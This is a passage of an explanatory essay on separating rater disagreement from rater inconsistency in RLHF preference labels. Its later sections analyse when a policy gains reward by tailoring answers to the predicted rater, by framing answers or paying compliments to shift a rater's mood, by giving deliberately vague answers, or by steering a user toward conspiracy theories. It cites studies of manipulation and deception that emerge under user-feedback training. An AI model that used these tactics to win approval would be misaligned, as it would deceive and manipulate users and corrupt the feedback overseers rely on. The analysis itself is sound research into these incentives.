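A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't use repeat labels. One rater might give 90 to every request that touches on violence, while another gives 10 to a question about a historical battle and 95 to a request for help with an attack. The second rater has the higher variance within the theme and could look less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next month. Raters who condemn a whole theme will tend to have both low ratios and high harm scores. The correlation may therefore reflect how finely raters distinguish between requests rather than how stable their judgments are.

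### What filtering people out may distort

If that is what the ratio picks up, a filter based on it would remove raters who make distinctions within a topic and keep those who judge by topic. A model trained on the remaining labels might refuse the history question as well as the dangerous one. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering is less likely to exclude a particular demographic group. It could still exclude a particular view of what counts as harmful. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

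Even a filter that used repeat labels would change which people the pool represents. In a pool where 30% of raters always choose A, as Ana does, 30% always choose B, as Ben does, and 40% toss a coin, persistent disagreement is 0.6. Removing the coin-tossers raises it to 1, the maximum, and the public then appears evenly split between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B. The discarded labels carried no information about whether A is better than B, but they showed that many people had no firm preference.

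### Contradictions that may be reasonable

Some people give contradictory labels without making a mistake. Suppose a woman wants blunt feedback at work and comfort at home. After a failed presentation, she prefers the answer that lists her errors when she is at her desk and the sympathetic answer when she is on her sofa. She is consistent, because her needs differ between the two places, but a dataset that omits the setting will record a contradiction.

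Dana, who is swayed by a mention of emissions or waste, produces the same pattern of labels. One way to tell the two women apart is to show each her two labels side by side, much as Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed annotators their earlier explanations. The first woman would probably stand by both labels, whereas Dana might withdraw one. This distinction doesn't help a model that only has to predict the next label, because the circumstances predict the choice in both cases.

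When a rater changes a label because she has learned something, the two labels don't deserve equal weight. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified manipulation techniques in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels for the techniques was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with about 0.32 between annotators. Some changes had a clear direction. In the second round, annotators used the category "liking" 25.2% less often and "labeling" 46.4% more often.

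The researchers interpret this as growing competence. Language models trained on the second-round labels were slightly better at predicting the labels from the middle stretch, with an overlap score of 0.536 versus 0.521 in the clearest comparison. But the same annotators produced the test labels, so the gain could reflect shared habits as easily as better judgment. The annotators also reported a heavier workload by the end, so the later label may not always be better.

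Not every change over time reflects learning, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function, doing this three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Her labels agreed only weakly, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the readings went through much the same functions but often started them one step earlier or later. The data come from one person, and she noticed the pattern before devising a test for it. Still, the study shows that changes can be orderly even when neither version is an improvement and nobody knows in advance which way the next reading will shift.

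The last case is a man who says he wants an honest critic but always picks the flattering answer. His labels never contradict each other, so he is consistent by the definition. They conflict only with his stated wish, which they don't record. Perhaps the wish is his considered view and the choices are a weakness, or perhaps he only says what he thinks he ought to want. In either case, a reward model trained on his choices will learn to favor flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Screening raters for consistency would not prevent this, because this man would pass.

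## Telling the two apart from the data

When anonymous labels split evenly between answers A and B, collecting more of them would confirm the split without showing whether raters disagree with each other or individual raters are inconsistent. To tell the two apart, the developer has to know which labels came from the same person.

### What anonymous labels determine

Saravanan and colleagues use three quantities to describe how a pool of raters judges one pair of answers. Mu is the average preference, the mean label when A counts as +1 and B as −1. Tau is the persistent disagreement already described, the variance of raters' personal averages. Alpha is the average probability that a rater would express no strict preference if the form allowed it, for example by calling a tie or declining to choose. An alpha of 0.3 could mean that three raters in ten never have a preference, or that every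 rater lacks one three times in ten.

The researchers assume that a rater who has no preference but must choose picks A or B with equal probability. The chance that a label favours A is then (1 + mu) / 2. This formula doesn't include tau or alpha, so two pools with the same mu have the same chance of producing a label that favours A, even if their tau and alpha differ.

The main theorem gives the exact ranges of alpha and tau for a given mu. Alpha can take any value from 0 to 1 − |mu|, and tau can take any value from 0 to 1 − alpha − mu². Tau reaches its maximum when every rater is either completely firm or completely indifferent. Firm raters have personal averages of +1 or −1, whose squares are 1, and indifferent raters have averages of 0. The mean square is therefore 1 − alpha, and subtracting mu² gives the variance.

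If 70 labels in 100 favour A, mu is 0.4, and at least three very different pools could have produced them:

| Pool | Tau | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 0.24 | 0.6 |

If a test uses only anonymous labels to tell two such pools apart, its two error rates add up to 1, whatever algorithm it uses. For example, a test that always classifies the first pool correctly always misclassifies the second.

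The assumption that raters without a preference pick at random is also optimistic. Suppose A always appears first, and these raters pick the first answer 75% of the time. With an alpha of 0.4, A will get 60% of the labels even if the strict preferences are evenly balanced. The developer can't determine even mu from anonymous labels without knowing how indifferent raters choose. Shuffling the order removes this bias, but raters without a preference may have other habits, such as picking the longer answer.

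### What a repeat label adds

If a rater labels the same item twice, we can compare how often two raters disagree with how often one rater disagrees with themselves. The difference between the two rates is half of tau.

The product of two labels is +1 if they match and −1 if they conflict, so the disagreement rate is (1 − average product) / 2.

If the labels come from two different raters, drawn independently, the average product is mu × mu:

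disagreement between two raters = (1 − mu²) / 2

If both labels come from one rater whose personal average is m, and the rater judges afresh each time, the average product for that rater is m². Across the pool, the mean of m² equals mu² + tau, because a variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

disagreement of one rater with themselves = (1 − mu² − tau) / 2

The first rate minus the second is tau / 2, so the developer can estimate tau by doubling the difference.

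In the following three pools, the labels split evenly between A and B, so mu is 0 and two different raters disagree half the time.

| Pool | Disagreement between two raters | Disagreement of one rater with themselves | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose A 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

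Each rater in the last pool gives their usual label 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time, so they contradict their own earlier label with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18.

The same subtraction gives a rough estimate from existing data. The crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. The gap of 7.5 percentage points corresponds to a tau of 0.15 if every label had two options. If the workers had been perfectly consistent, the same disagreement between them would have meant a tau of 0.67. Most of the disagreement between workers in this dataset therefore seems to come from their own inconsistency. This may not hold for comparisons of chatbot answers, because the texts in the study were deliberately contentious.

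### How many repeats a developer needs

Estimating tau for a single comparison takes many raters. If 32 raters each judge a pair of answers twice, choosing at random each time, the true value is 0, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 and could come out at 0.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 raters.

Estimating the average tau over a dataset takes far fewer labels. A developer could collect one repeat label on each of several hundred comparisons, along with labels from a few other raters, and average the gaps. The average would indicate how much of the conflict in the dataset is persistent, but not which comparisons divide people.

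Small samples also bias the simplest estimate of tau downward. That estimate is the average product of the repeated labels minus the square of the mean label, and chance variation makes the square too large on average. With ten single labels on an evenly split pair, the expected shortfall is 0.1. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes this bias.

The method was tested only on synthetic data. In the main test, a program generated labels for 360 comparisons: 120 with little persistent disagreement and few missing preferences, 120 with more persistent disagreement (a tau of 0.35), and 120 with more missing preferences (an alpha of 0.35). All three groups had the same set of average preferences. A rule that used only single labels sorted the comparisons with close to chance accuracy. Repeat labels identified the comparisons with high tau, and a "no preference" option identified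 those with high alpha, but only the combination reliably identified all three kinds. The program followed the same assumptions as the proofs, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether real raters behave as the model assumes.

### What repeat labels leave open

Repeat labels cannot distinguish a rater whose opinion wavers from one who has no preference but has to choose anyway. Both give random labels, and tau is 0 for a pool of either kind. A "no preference" button measures alpha directly, but repeat labels are still needed because, if nobody presses the button and the labels split evenly, the raters could either hold firm, opposing opinions or all be wavering.

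A single button for abstaining groups raters who find the answers equally good with raters who think the answers cannot be compared. Separate buttons would distinguish them. If raters can abstain both times they compare the answers, the developer also learns whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether those who often abstain tend to choose A or B when they don't abstain.

Even a perfect estimate of tau doesn't show which camps exist. Suppose that in one pool, half of the raters rank the answer for nuclear power first, the balanced answer second and the answer against it last, while the other half rank them in reverse. In another pool, all six possible rankings are equally common. In both pools, every rater is consistent, every pair of answers splits 50–50, and tau is 1 for every pair. But nobody in the first pool ranks the balanced answer first, while a third of the second pool does.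 Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the two pools.

According to Saravanan and colleagues' summary of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025), binary comparisons are not enough to recover the different preferences in a pool of raters, but richer responses, such as rankings, can be enough.

### Linking labels on different questions

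A developer can also use a rater's identity without asking the rater the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of user has its own scores for the answers, and want to know how much the gap between two answers' scores varies between users.

They prove that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently without information about the annotators. An M-estimator is a method that chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data, as most machine learning does. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. They also extend the earlier finding that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine which answer has the higher average score. Their version holds for any continuous formula linking scores to choices, including Bradley–Terry.

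Despite the result on variance, we can separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater if we know which pairs of labels came from the same person, even when the two labels concern different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train an additional model to predict the probability that one person will make a given pair of choices on two comparisons, then apply it to the same comparison entered twice. This gives J1, the probability that a person chooses A both times, and J2, the probability that a person chooses A and then B. Their sum is the overall probability of choosing A, so J1 − (J1 + J2)² is the variance between people in that probability. It equals tau / 4, because a person's average label is twice their probability of choosing A, minus 1.

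For the pool whose members choose A either 90% or 10% of the time, J1 is 0.41, J2 is 0.09 and the variance is 0.16, which again gives a tau of 0.64. Shirali and colleagues then convert the variance into units of score by dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. This conversion is only approximate. It gives 2.56 here, whereas the raters' actual score gaps, +2.2 and −2.2, have a variance of about 4.8.

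Raters don't have to judge the same pair twice, so they have no earlier answer to remember. But the developer has to trust a model's prediction of how they would label a pair again, and that model may have been trained only on people's choices on different questions.

### Dividing up the variation in real labels

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the sources of variation in real data. They used data on the 500 items from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study of premises and hypotheses, including the later round in which the four annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations. They fitted mixed-effects models, which estimate how much an outcome varies with the item, the person and other groupings.

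They modelled three outcomes. The table gives the estimated variances, with each one's share of the total in its row in brackets.

| Outcome | Item | Labeller | Judge | Labeller–judge pair | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 (80%) | 0.09 (13%) | – | – | 0.05 (7%) |
| An annotator later rejects their own label | 0.00 (0%) | 1.41 (100%) | – | – | – |
| A judge accepts a label and its explanation | 0.94 (40%) | 0.02 (1%) | 1.16 (49%) | 0.23 (10%) | – |

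The shares leave out the chance variation built into this type of model, which has a variance of about 3.29. Including it reduces the judges' share in the last row from 49% to 21% and the items' share from 40% to 17%.

The apparent cause of the errors depends on how an error is defined. Most of the listed variation comes from the items when errors are measured against the consensus, but almost all of it comes from differences between annotators when errors are measured against the annotators' own later verdicts.

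Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators describe this dataset better than a single shared truth does. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. Annotators who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous item therefore tended to stand by their labels, which supports the conclusion. However, the ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotations to identify which items were ambiguous.

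The variances are weaker support. The judge component, the largest in the last row, reflects how readily each person accepts explanations in general. A strict judge and a lenient one differ consistently, but they may still agree about which label is right. The component for labeller–judge pairs is closer to a measure of whether people share a way of reading the items, and it accounts for only a tenth of the listed variation. In four of its 16 pairings, people judged their own work, so some of it may come from their tendency to approve of what they wrote.

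None of the models has a term for one person's stable view of one item, such as Ana's or Ben's view of nuclear power. If Ana and Ben were equally strict overall, the models would mostly treat their opposite views on that question as chance variation. Separating stable views from chance variation would require repeat labels on the same items. The later round doesn't quite provide these, because annotators were reviewing explanations instead of labelling the items afresh. The estimates also rest on only four people, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the components can be hard to tell apart when a dataset has few annotators and few repeats.

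### When repeat labels mislead

The tau / 2 result assumes that a rater judges afresh each time and that their personal average stays the same. Real raters can violate both assumptions, and the two violations cause errors in different directions.

The estimate of tau is too high when raters remember their earlier labels. If raters who label by coin toss remembered and copied their first label on 40% of repeats, they would contradict themselves on 30% of repeats instead of 50%. The formula would then give a tau of 0.4, even though no rater in the pool has a stable opinion.

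If raters change their views between their first and second labels, tau comes out too small. In a pool split evenly between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B, tau is 1. If a tenth of each group switched sides before the second label, the formula would give 0.8, as though the raters had been less firm all along. An event such as a reactor accident might also shift the whole pool's views in one direction. In that case, the developer should compare one rater's first label with another rater's second label, so that both disagreement rates cover the same period.

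A longer wait gives raters time to forget their earlier labels, but also to change their minds. The repeat studies described earlier used gaps of three days to ten months. Asking again at several intervals would show how quickly self-agreement falls, but the fall could come from forgotten labels, changed views or both. Labelling can itself change how people judge, as it may have done in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues.

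Circumstances that stay the same on both occasions can also pass for a stable opinion. Suppose every rater is like Dana, who chooses A 90% of the time when the question mentions emissions and 10% of the time when it mentions waste. A developer treats the two wordings as one question and shows each to half of the raters. The result then depends on which wording the raters see the second time:

| Wording on the second occasion | Disagreement of one rater with themselves | Estimated tau |
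|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| The other one | 0.82 | −0.64 |

All the raters are alike, so the true tau is 0, but repeating the wording makes them look like two groups that disagree. Switching the wording gives a negative estimate of tau. A variance can't be negative, so the developer can tell that an assumption has failed. The developer can randomize wording and answer order, but mood and surroundings are harder to control, and two labels from the same afternoon may share both.

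The raters who return for a second round may also be more careful than those who drop out. Calculating both disagreement rates from the same people avoids comparing two different groups, but the results still describe only those who returned.

Even a perfect repeat study could not distinguish a stable error from a stable value. Saravanan and colleagues note that tau also includes lasting differences in how raters understand the task. Chew and colleagues similarly note that annotators who reliably agree with each other may share a shortcut, such as judging by how many words two sentences have in common. A rater who always rejects A because of a false belief about carbon emissions raises tau as much as someone who rejects it on principle. If the mistaken rater learns the truth between the two labels and switches to A, the formula counts the correction as inconsistency.

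## What a model gains by knowing who will judge it

Stable differences between raters also determine how much more reward a policy could earn if it knew who would judge its answer. In this section, a policy's having an "incentive" to do something means that doing it would raise the policy's expected reward, whether or not the policy has anything like a goal.

### Two raters who want opposite answers

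In an invented example, answer A supports nuclear power and answer B opposes it. Ana approves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, and Ben's probabilities are the reverse. Half of the users are like Ana and half are like Ben. Thumbs-up clicks train the policy directly, and each one earns it one point. A policy that gives everyone the same answer, whether A or B, averages 0.55 points per answer. A policy that is told which kind of user will judge can give A to users like Ana and B to users like Ben, and average 0.9.

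The policy usually has to guess which rater will judge its answer. If it guesses right with probability q, tailoring the answer to its guess earns an expected reward of 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.7q. Guessing at random gives 0.55, the same as giving everyone A. If Ana and Ben each approve the balanced answer C with probability 0.6, C earns 0.6 without any guessing, so tailoring does better only when q is above about 0.57.

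The threshold rises when most raters agree:

| Policy | Half of raters like Ana | 80% like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Always B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tailoring, right 70% of the time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tailoring, always right | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the 80% pool, tailoring to a rater cue beats "always A" only if q exceeds 0.8, because a policy can reach 80% accuracy by assuming that every rater is Ana.

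A model can gain from a cue that appears in only some conversations. Suppose a tenth of the users in the evenly split pool reveal their view and the rest don't. Guessing for everyone would be right 55% of the time and earn 0.585, less than the balanced answer. But a policy that tailors its answer to the users who reveal their view and gives C to the others earns 0.63. This policy would look balanced in nine conversations out of ten.

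Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the same comparison as a game. A player picks one of two answers, and then the game draws a user at random to judge it. In a changed version, the player sees the user before picking. If z is the probability that a user prefers A, the best possible win rates are:

picking first: max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

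seeing the user first: E[max(z, 1 − z)]

Here E means the average over users. If 51% of users always prefer A and 49% always prefer B, a model that chooses before seeing the user wins 51% of the time at best, while one that sees the user first can win every time. Barreto and colleagues use the game to argue for reward models that adapt to individuals. The win rates are the same whether the tailored answer helps the user or only pleases them.

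They write the second win rate as strictly higher, but this is true only if raters have different favourites. If one rater prefers A 90% of the time and another prefers it 60% of the time, A is the best choice for both, and the win rate is 75% whether or not the model knows who will judge. These raters' average labels are 0.8 and 0.2, so persistent disagreement is 0.09. Raters can therefore have some persistent disagreement without giving the model any incentive to tailor its responses.

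### One rater whose approval varies

Dana, who contradicts herself, might approve A and B at random, each with probability 0.55. Every policy that chooses between them would then earn 0.55, and knowing her name or history would not raise that. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed most of their cases of inconsistency to raters having no opinion. If they were right, a policy would have had little to gain from learning about those raters.

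Now suppose Dana's approval depends on what she is thinking about. When it is emissions, she approves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. When it is waste, the probabilities are reversed. If she thinks about each half the time, the model gets an average reward of 0.55 by always giving A, 0.9 by correctly identifying which one she is thinking about, and 0.2 + 0.7q by guessing with accuracy q. These are the same rewards as with Ana and Ben.

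The incentive comes from being able to predict the rater's judgment, and it can arise with one rater or several. A mood that shows in Dana's message, or a word in her question that brings waste to mind, is as useful to the policy as a sign that the rater is Ben. If the policy can only choose an answer to fit her mood, it gains nothing from a mood that leaves no trace.

### Changing the rater's state

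An answer's opening doesn't change who Ana is, but it may change Dana's state of mind. An answer that opens with two paragraphs on emissions may get Dana thinking about emissions before she judges it.

Suppose such an opening works with probability s whenever Dana would otherwise have been thinking about waste. Giving her A with this opening earns 0.9 half the time and 0.2 + 0.7s the other half, or 0.55 + 0.35s on average. That beats the balanced answer when s is above about 0.14. If the opening always works, A earns 0.9 even though the policy has no information about her state. Hiding rater cues from a policy therefore removes the reward for choosing an answer to suit the rater, but not for framing an answer so that the rater comes to like it.

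A policy can gain by changing a rater's state even when it would gain nothing by knowing that state. Suppose that Dana approves A with probability 0.95 when she is cheerful and 0.5 when she is irritable, and is less likely to approve any other answer in either mood. The policy should give her A in both moods, so knowing her mood doesn't help it. If the two moods are equally common, she approves A with an overall probability of 0.725, but a compliment that reliably cheered her up would raise that to 0.95.

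Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, formally distinguish these cases. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker could do better by observing it before acting. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to it. An instrumental control incentive exists if the decision-maker's influence on the variable affects its reward. They draw each situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that a control incentive is possible only if a path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. No arrow runs from the answer to who Ana is, but arrows do run from the answer to Dana's state of mind and from there to her label. The diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are.

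One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. Its designers want it to suit users' interests, but not to polarize users so that their clicks become easier to predict. They propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then earns no extra reward for changing the user's opinions, but is still rewarded for finding posts the user already likes. The proposal fails if the predictions include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

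A reward model in RLHF is also a separate predictor, but it usually learns from people who judge an answer after reading it, so their labels already include any effect the framing had on them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use "cognitive state" for anything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and ask which state's evaluations a training method uses. They compare standard RLHF to maximizing approval in the person's final state, which they argue places no limit on how a system influences people, because their earlier views don't count.

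Influencing a user can also increase a system's total reward over several steps. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a user doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them after becoming a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. If the system counts his approval at each moment, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a single action permanently changes the person's state. A system that plans far enough ahead will make that change if the new state allows a higher long-run average reward than the old one.

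Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and damages trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it.

The distinction between a person and a state is somewhat blurry. A policy cannot swap Ben for Ana, but in a long conversation it might persuade Ben to support nuclear power. Carroll and colleagues would count that as a change of state, since their definition of state includes preferences.

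### What the reward model has to read

In ordinary RLHF, the policy's reward is the reward model's score, which depends only on the prompt and the answer. Suppose Ana writes in her prompt that she worries about the climate, asks a question, and judges the replies herself. If many users do the same and tend to prefer one answer, the reward model can learn to score that answer higher after such a remark, and the policy gets more reward for giving it.

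If Ana writes only the question, the reward model gives each answer one score, based on both Ana's and Ben's labels. The policy may still recognize her, perhaps from a stored record of earlier conversations, but it gets no more reward for giving A to her than to Ben. Tailoring also fails if the reward model receives a cue that the policy lacks, because the policy cannot act on it.

Some methods train the policy directly on users' feedback, without a separate reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used one that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. With these methods, the cue about who will judge only has to be in the policy's input.

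The cue must also contain information about the person who gives the label. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. When a contractor judges the answer to a customer's question, a remark about the climate in that question indicates the customer's views rather than the contractor's. Agreeing with the remark earns reward only if contractors favour answers that fit the customer's view.

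The evidence is mixed on whether raters prefer answers that match their own views. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A reward model can learn a general rule of favouring agreement with whatever view the prompt expresses, so neither it nor the policy has to identify the particular person judging the answer.

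*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker effect among people who had not asked the question. The researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote the answers to agree with the user more effusively. Paid annotators chose the effusive version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing outside annotators with AI judges might therefore increase the reward for agreement. But the flattery in these answers was heavy, and people might respond better to subtler agreement.

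A developer can also give the reward model the rater's identity on purpose. In the design by Barreto and colleagues, each rater has an anonymous ID. The reward model learns features that describe answers and the weight each rater gives each one. An answer's score for a rater is the sum of its features, multiplied by that rater's weights. If one feature were support for nuclear power, Ana's weight on it would be positive and Ben's negative. New users would judge a few answers so that the system could estimate their weights.

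A reward model may respond to who the rater is even when its inputs leave out names and IDs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. If race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, the best predictor will respond to race even though race isn't an input. A prompt could carry information about its author in the same way.

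### What pays when nobody knows the rater

Without a cue about who will judge, the policy has to give everyone the same answer, and the balanced answer doesn't always earn the most reward. If a share p of raters are like Ana, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p for A and 0.9 − 0.7p for B. The balanced answer's 0.6 is the highest of the three only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Outside that range, the majority's favourite has the highest expected reward. Similarly, the college chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues learned from most students' preferences to mention the Pell Grant less often.

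The form of the feedback also affects which answer does best. Suppose Ana always ranks the answers A, C, B, and Ben always ranks them B, C, A. If half the raters rank like Ana and half like Ben, every comparison is a tie. C, the balanced answer, loses the small lead it had under thumbs-up ratings because comparisons don't show that both raters find it acceptable. A few raters who ranked C first would restore its lead.

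The model could also give an answer so vague that each side takes it as agreement, such as that the country should choose the energy policy most responsible towards future generations. Ana would think of the climate, and Ben would think of the waste. If each approves it with probability 0.75, it beats the balanced answer in any pool, and tailoring has to be correct about 79% of the time to beat it. The balanced answer tells Ana about waste and Ben about emissions, which may make them less likely to approve it. The vague answer gives them nothing to object to, but it doesn't help them decide.

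*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that diplomats deliberately leave clauses open so that states with different interests can agree to them. It also describes the opposite danger, in which a model settles on one meaning of "equality" for one user and a different one for another. A policy with no cue about who will rate it could earn approval by leaving the word open, but such a cue could let it earn more by giving each user the meaning they prefer.

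Studies of elections offer some evidence that vagueness can win approval. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) used survey experiments to vary how precisely candidates stated their positions. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. Voters assumed that vague candidates from their own party held views close to their own, but did not assume that vague candidates from the other party held views especially far from theirs.

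*Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Jensen, 2007) starts from psychological theories suggesting that voters think a candidate's position is closer to their own than it is if they like the candidate, and further away than it is if they don't. If raters behave similarly, vague answers would do well with raters who already like the chatbot and badly with those who distrust it.

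Reward models may favour vagueness even when people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions about language-processing research, replacing a few specific claims with many general ones. Four reward models chose the vague version more often than people did, and on average they disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters penalize vague claims less in the training data because such claims are harder to prove false. In this study, "vague" meant unspecific, not open to two opposing readings. A policy could therefore earn reward for vagueness through the reward model's errors, even if raters with opposing views don't each read the answer as agreeing with them.

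### From an incentive to a trained policy

A model gains from tailoring its answers to the rater only if three conditions hold. First, different raters, or the same rater in different states, must favour different answers. Second, the model's input must contain a cue that predicts which answer the rater will favour, accurately enough that tailoring beats always giving the best single answer. Third, the reward must vary with that cue, either because the reward model also receives it or because the rater's own feedback trains the policy directly.

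The gain from tailoring must also exceed any extra penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point. In the evenly split pool, perfect tailoring earns 0.3 more than the balanced answer, so the balanced answer would still score higher if the extra penalty were above 0.3. A model can frame an answer to change the rater's state without any cue, but this works only if the rater is open to influence and judges after the framing has taken effect.

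Even when all of this holds, training may not find the best policy, because it can reinforce only the answers the policy produces. If a policy writes a one-sided answer once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts will contain about three. Williams and colleagues write that it was "not a given" that harmful ways of winning approval would emerge in their experiments. They started from a safety-trained model that rarely behaved badly, and their method relied on random sampling to find better-scoring answers. Such behaviour did emerge with simulated users within a few rounds of training. But when they trained over up to ten steps of conversation, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two steps.

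Tailoring is easier to discover if it can develop in stages. A policy that starts by giving everyone C could learn to give Ana A while still giving Ben C, which would raise its average reward from 0.6 to 0.75. But until the policy links the cue to the answer, trying A more often means giving it to Ben too, and giving everyone A would lower the average reward to 0.55. Training could therefore discourage A before the policy learns to give it only to Ana, especially if the cue is subtle.

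Rare groups raise a similar problem. If only 2% of raters are like Ben, always giving A earns an average reward of 0.886 and perfect tailoring earns 0.9, a gain of only 0.014. But within Ben's own conversations, switching from A to B raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.9. A training method that scores each conversation separately can learn from that difference if the data includes enough people like Ben and the model can identify them. Williams and colleagues make the same point about users who reward harmful answers. Even if these users are only 2% of the population, a policy must treat them differently from everyone else to earn the maximum reward.

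## Whether a model can tell which rater it faces

With Ana and Ben, tailoring beats the balanced answer only if the model correctly guesses the rater more than about 57% of the time. If the developer supplies Ana's ID, the model could predict her labels from her earlier ones. If she is a stranger, it might infer from her message what kind of person she is. It might also recognize her individually from her prose or details she mentions. Researchers have tested these three abilities in separate experiments, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the others.

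### Predicting the labels of a known rater

Much of this research predates 2025, and most of it concerns people who label single texts rather than compare chatbot answers. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture how that person labels. They added a second vector based only on how often the person had used each label on other texts. Adding both vectors to BERT, an early language model, raised its accuracy at predicting an individual's label from 47.1% to 64.6% on a dataset where 1,481 people rated sentiment on a five-point scale. On a hate speech dataset, the best result for BERT was a rise from 75.1% to 76.7%.

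The large gain on sentiment is less relevant to tailoring than it looks. The vector of label frequencies alone raised accuracy to 62.9%, so most of the improvement could come from knowing which raters often pick "very negative" and which stay near the middle of the scale. Knowing that a rater is harsh about everything doesn't help a policy choose between A and B, because that rater will give both low scores.

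In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) described the raters in words instead. Each rater had scored about 20 texts from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and answered questions about their background and experience of online content. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual ratings.

| Information supplied with the text | Average error |
|---|---|
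| None | 0.88 |
| Rater's ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Rater IDs made the predictions slightly worse, perhaps because a language model makes better use of a description than of an arbitrary number. IDs can still be useful, since an earlier system with a different design reached an error of 0.61 on the same data using IDs and demographics. The dataset didn't include IDs, so the researchers created one for each distinct set of answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. A full description therefore identifies a person almost as well as a name would, and some of the improvement may come from learning individual habits rather than group differences.

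Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found evidence of this in other data. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on five tasks such as judging politeness and safety. The data contained about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and giving it an ID for each rater improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID didn't improve them substantially further. Demographics helped most with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data and gave no consistent benefit for people with common combinations, so the model had apparently learned to use a rare combination as an ID.

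IDs and demographics improved predictions negligibly at most for people whose labels the model had not trained on. Deng and colleagues found something similar, and on sentiment their vectors lowered accuracy for new people from 43.9% to 37.9%. To predict Ana's labels, then, a model mainly needs her past labels, and her age and education are a poor substitute.

### Inferring what kind of person is writing

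In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer the traits of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

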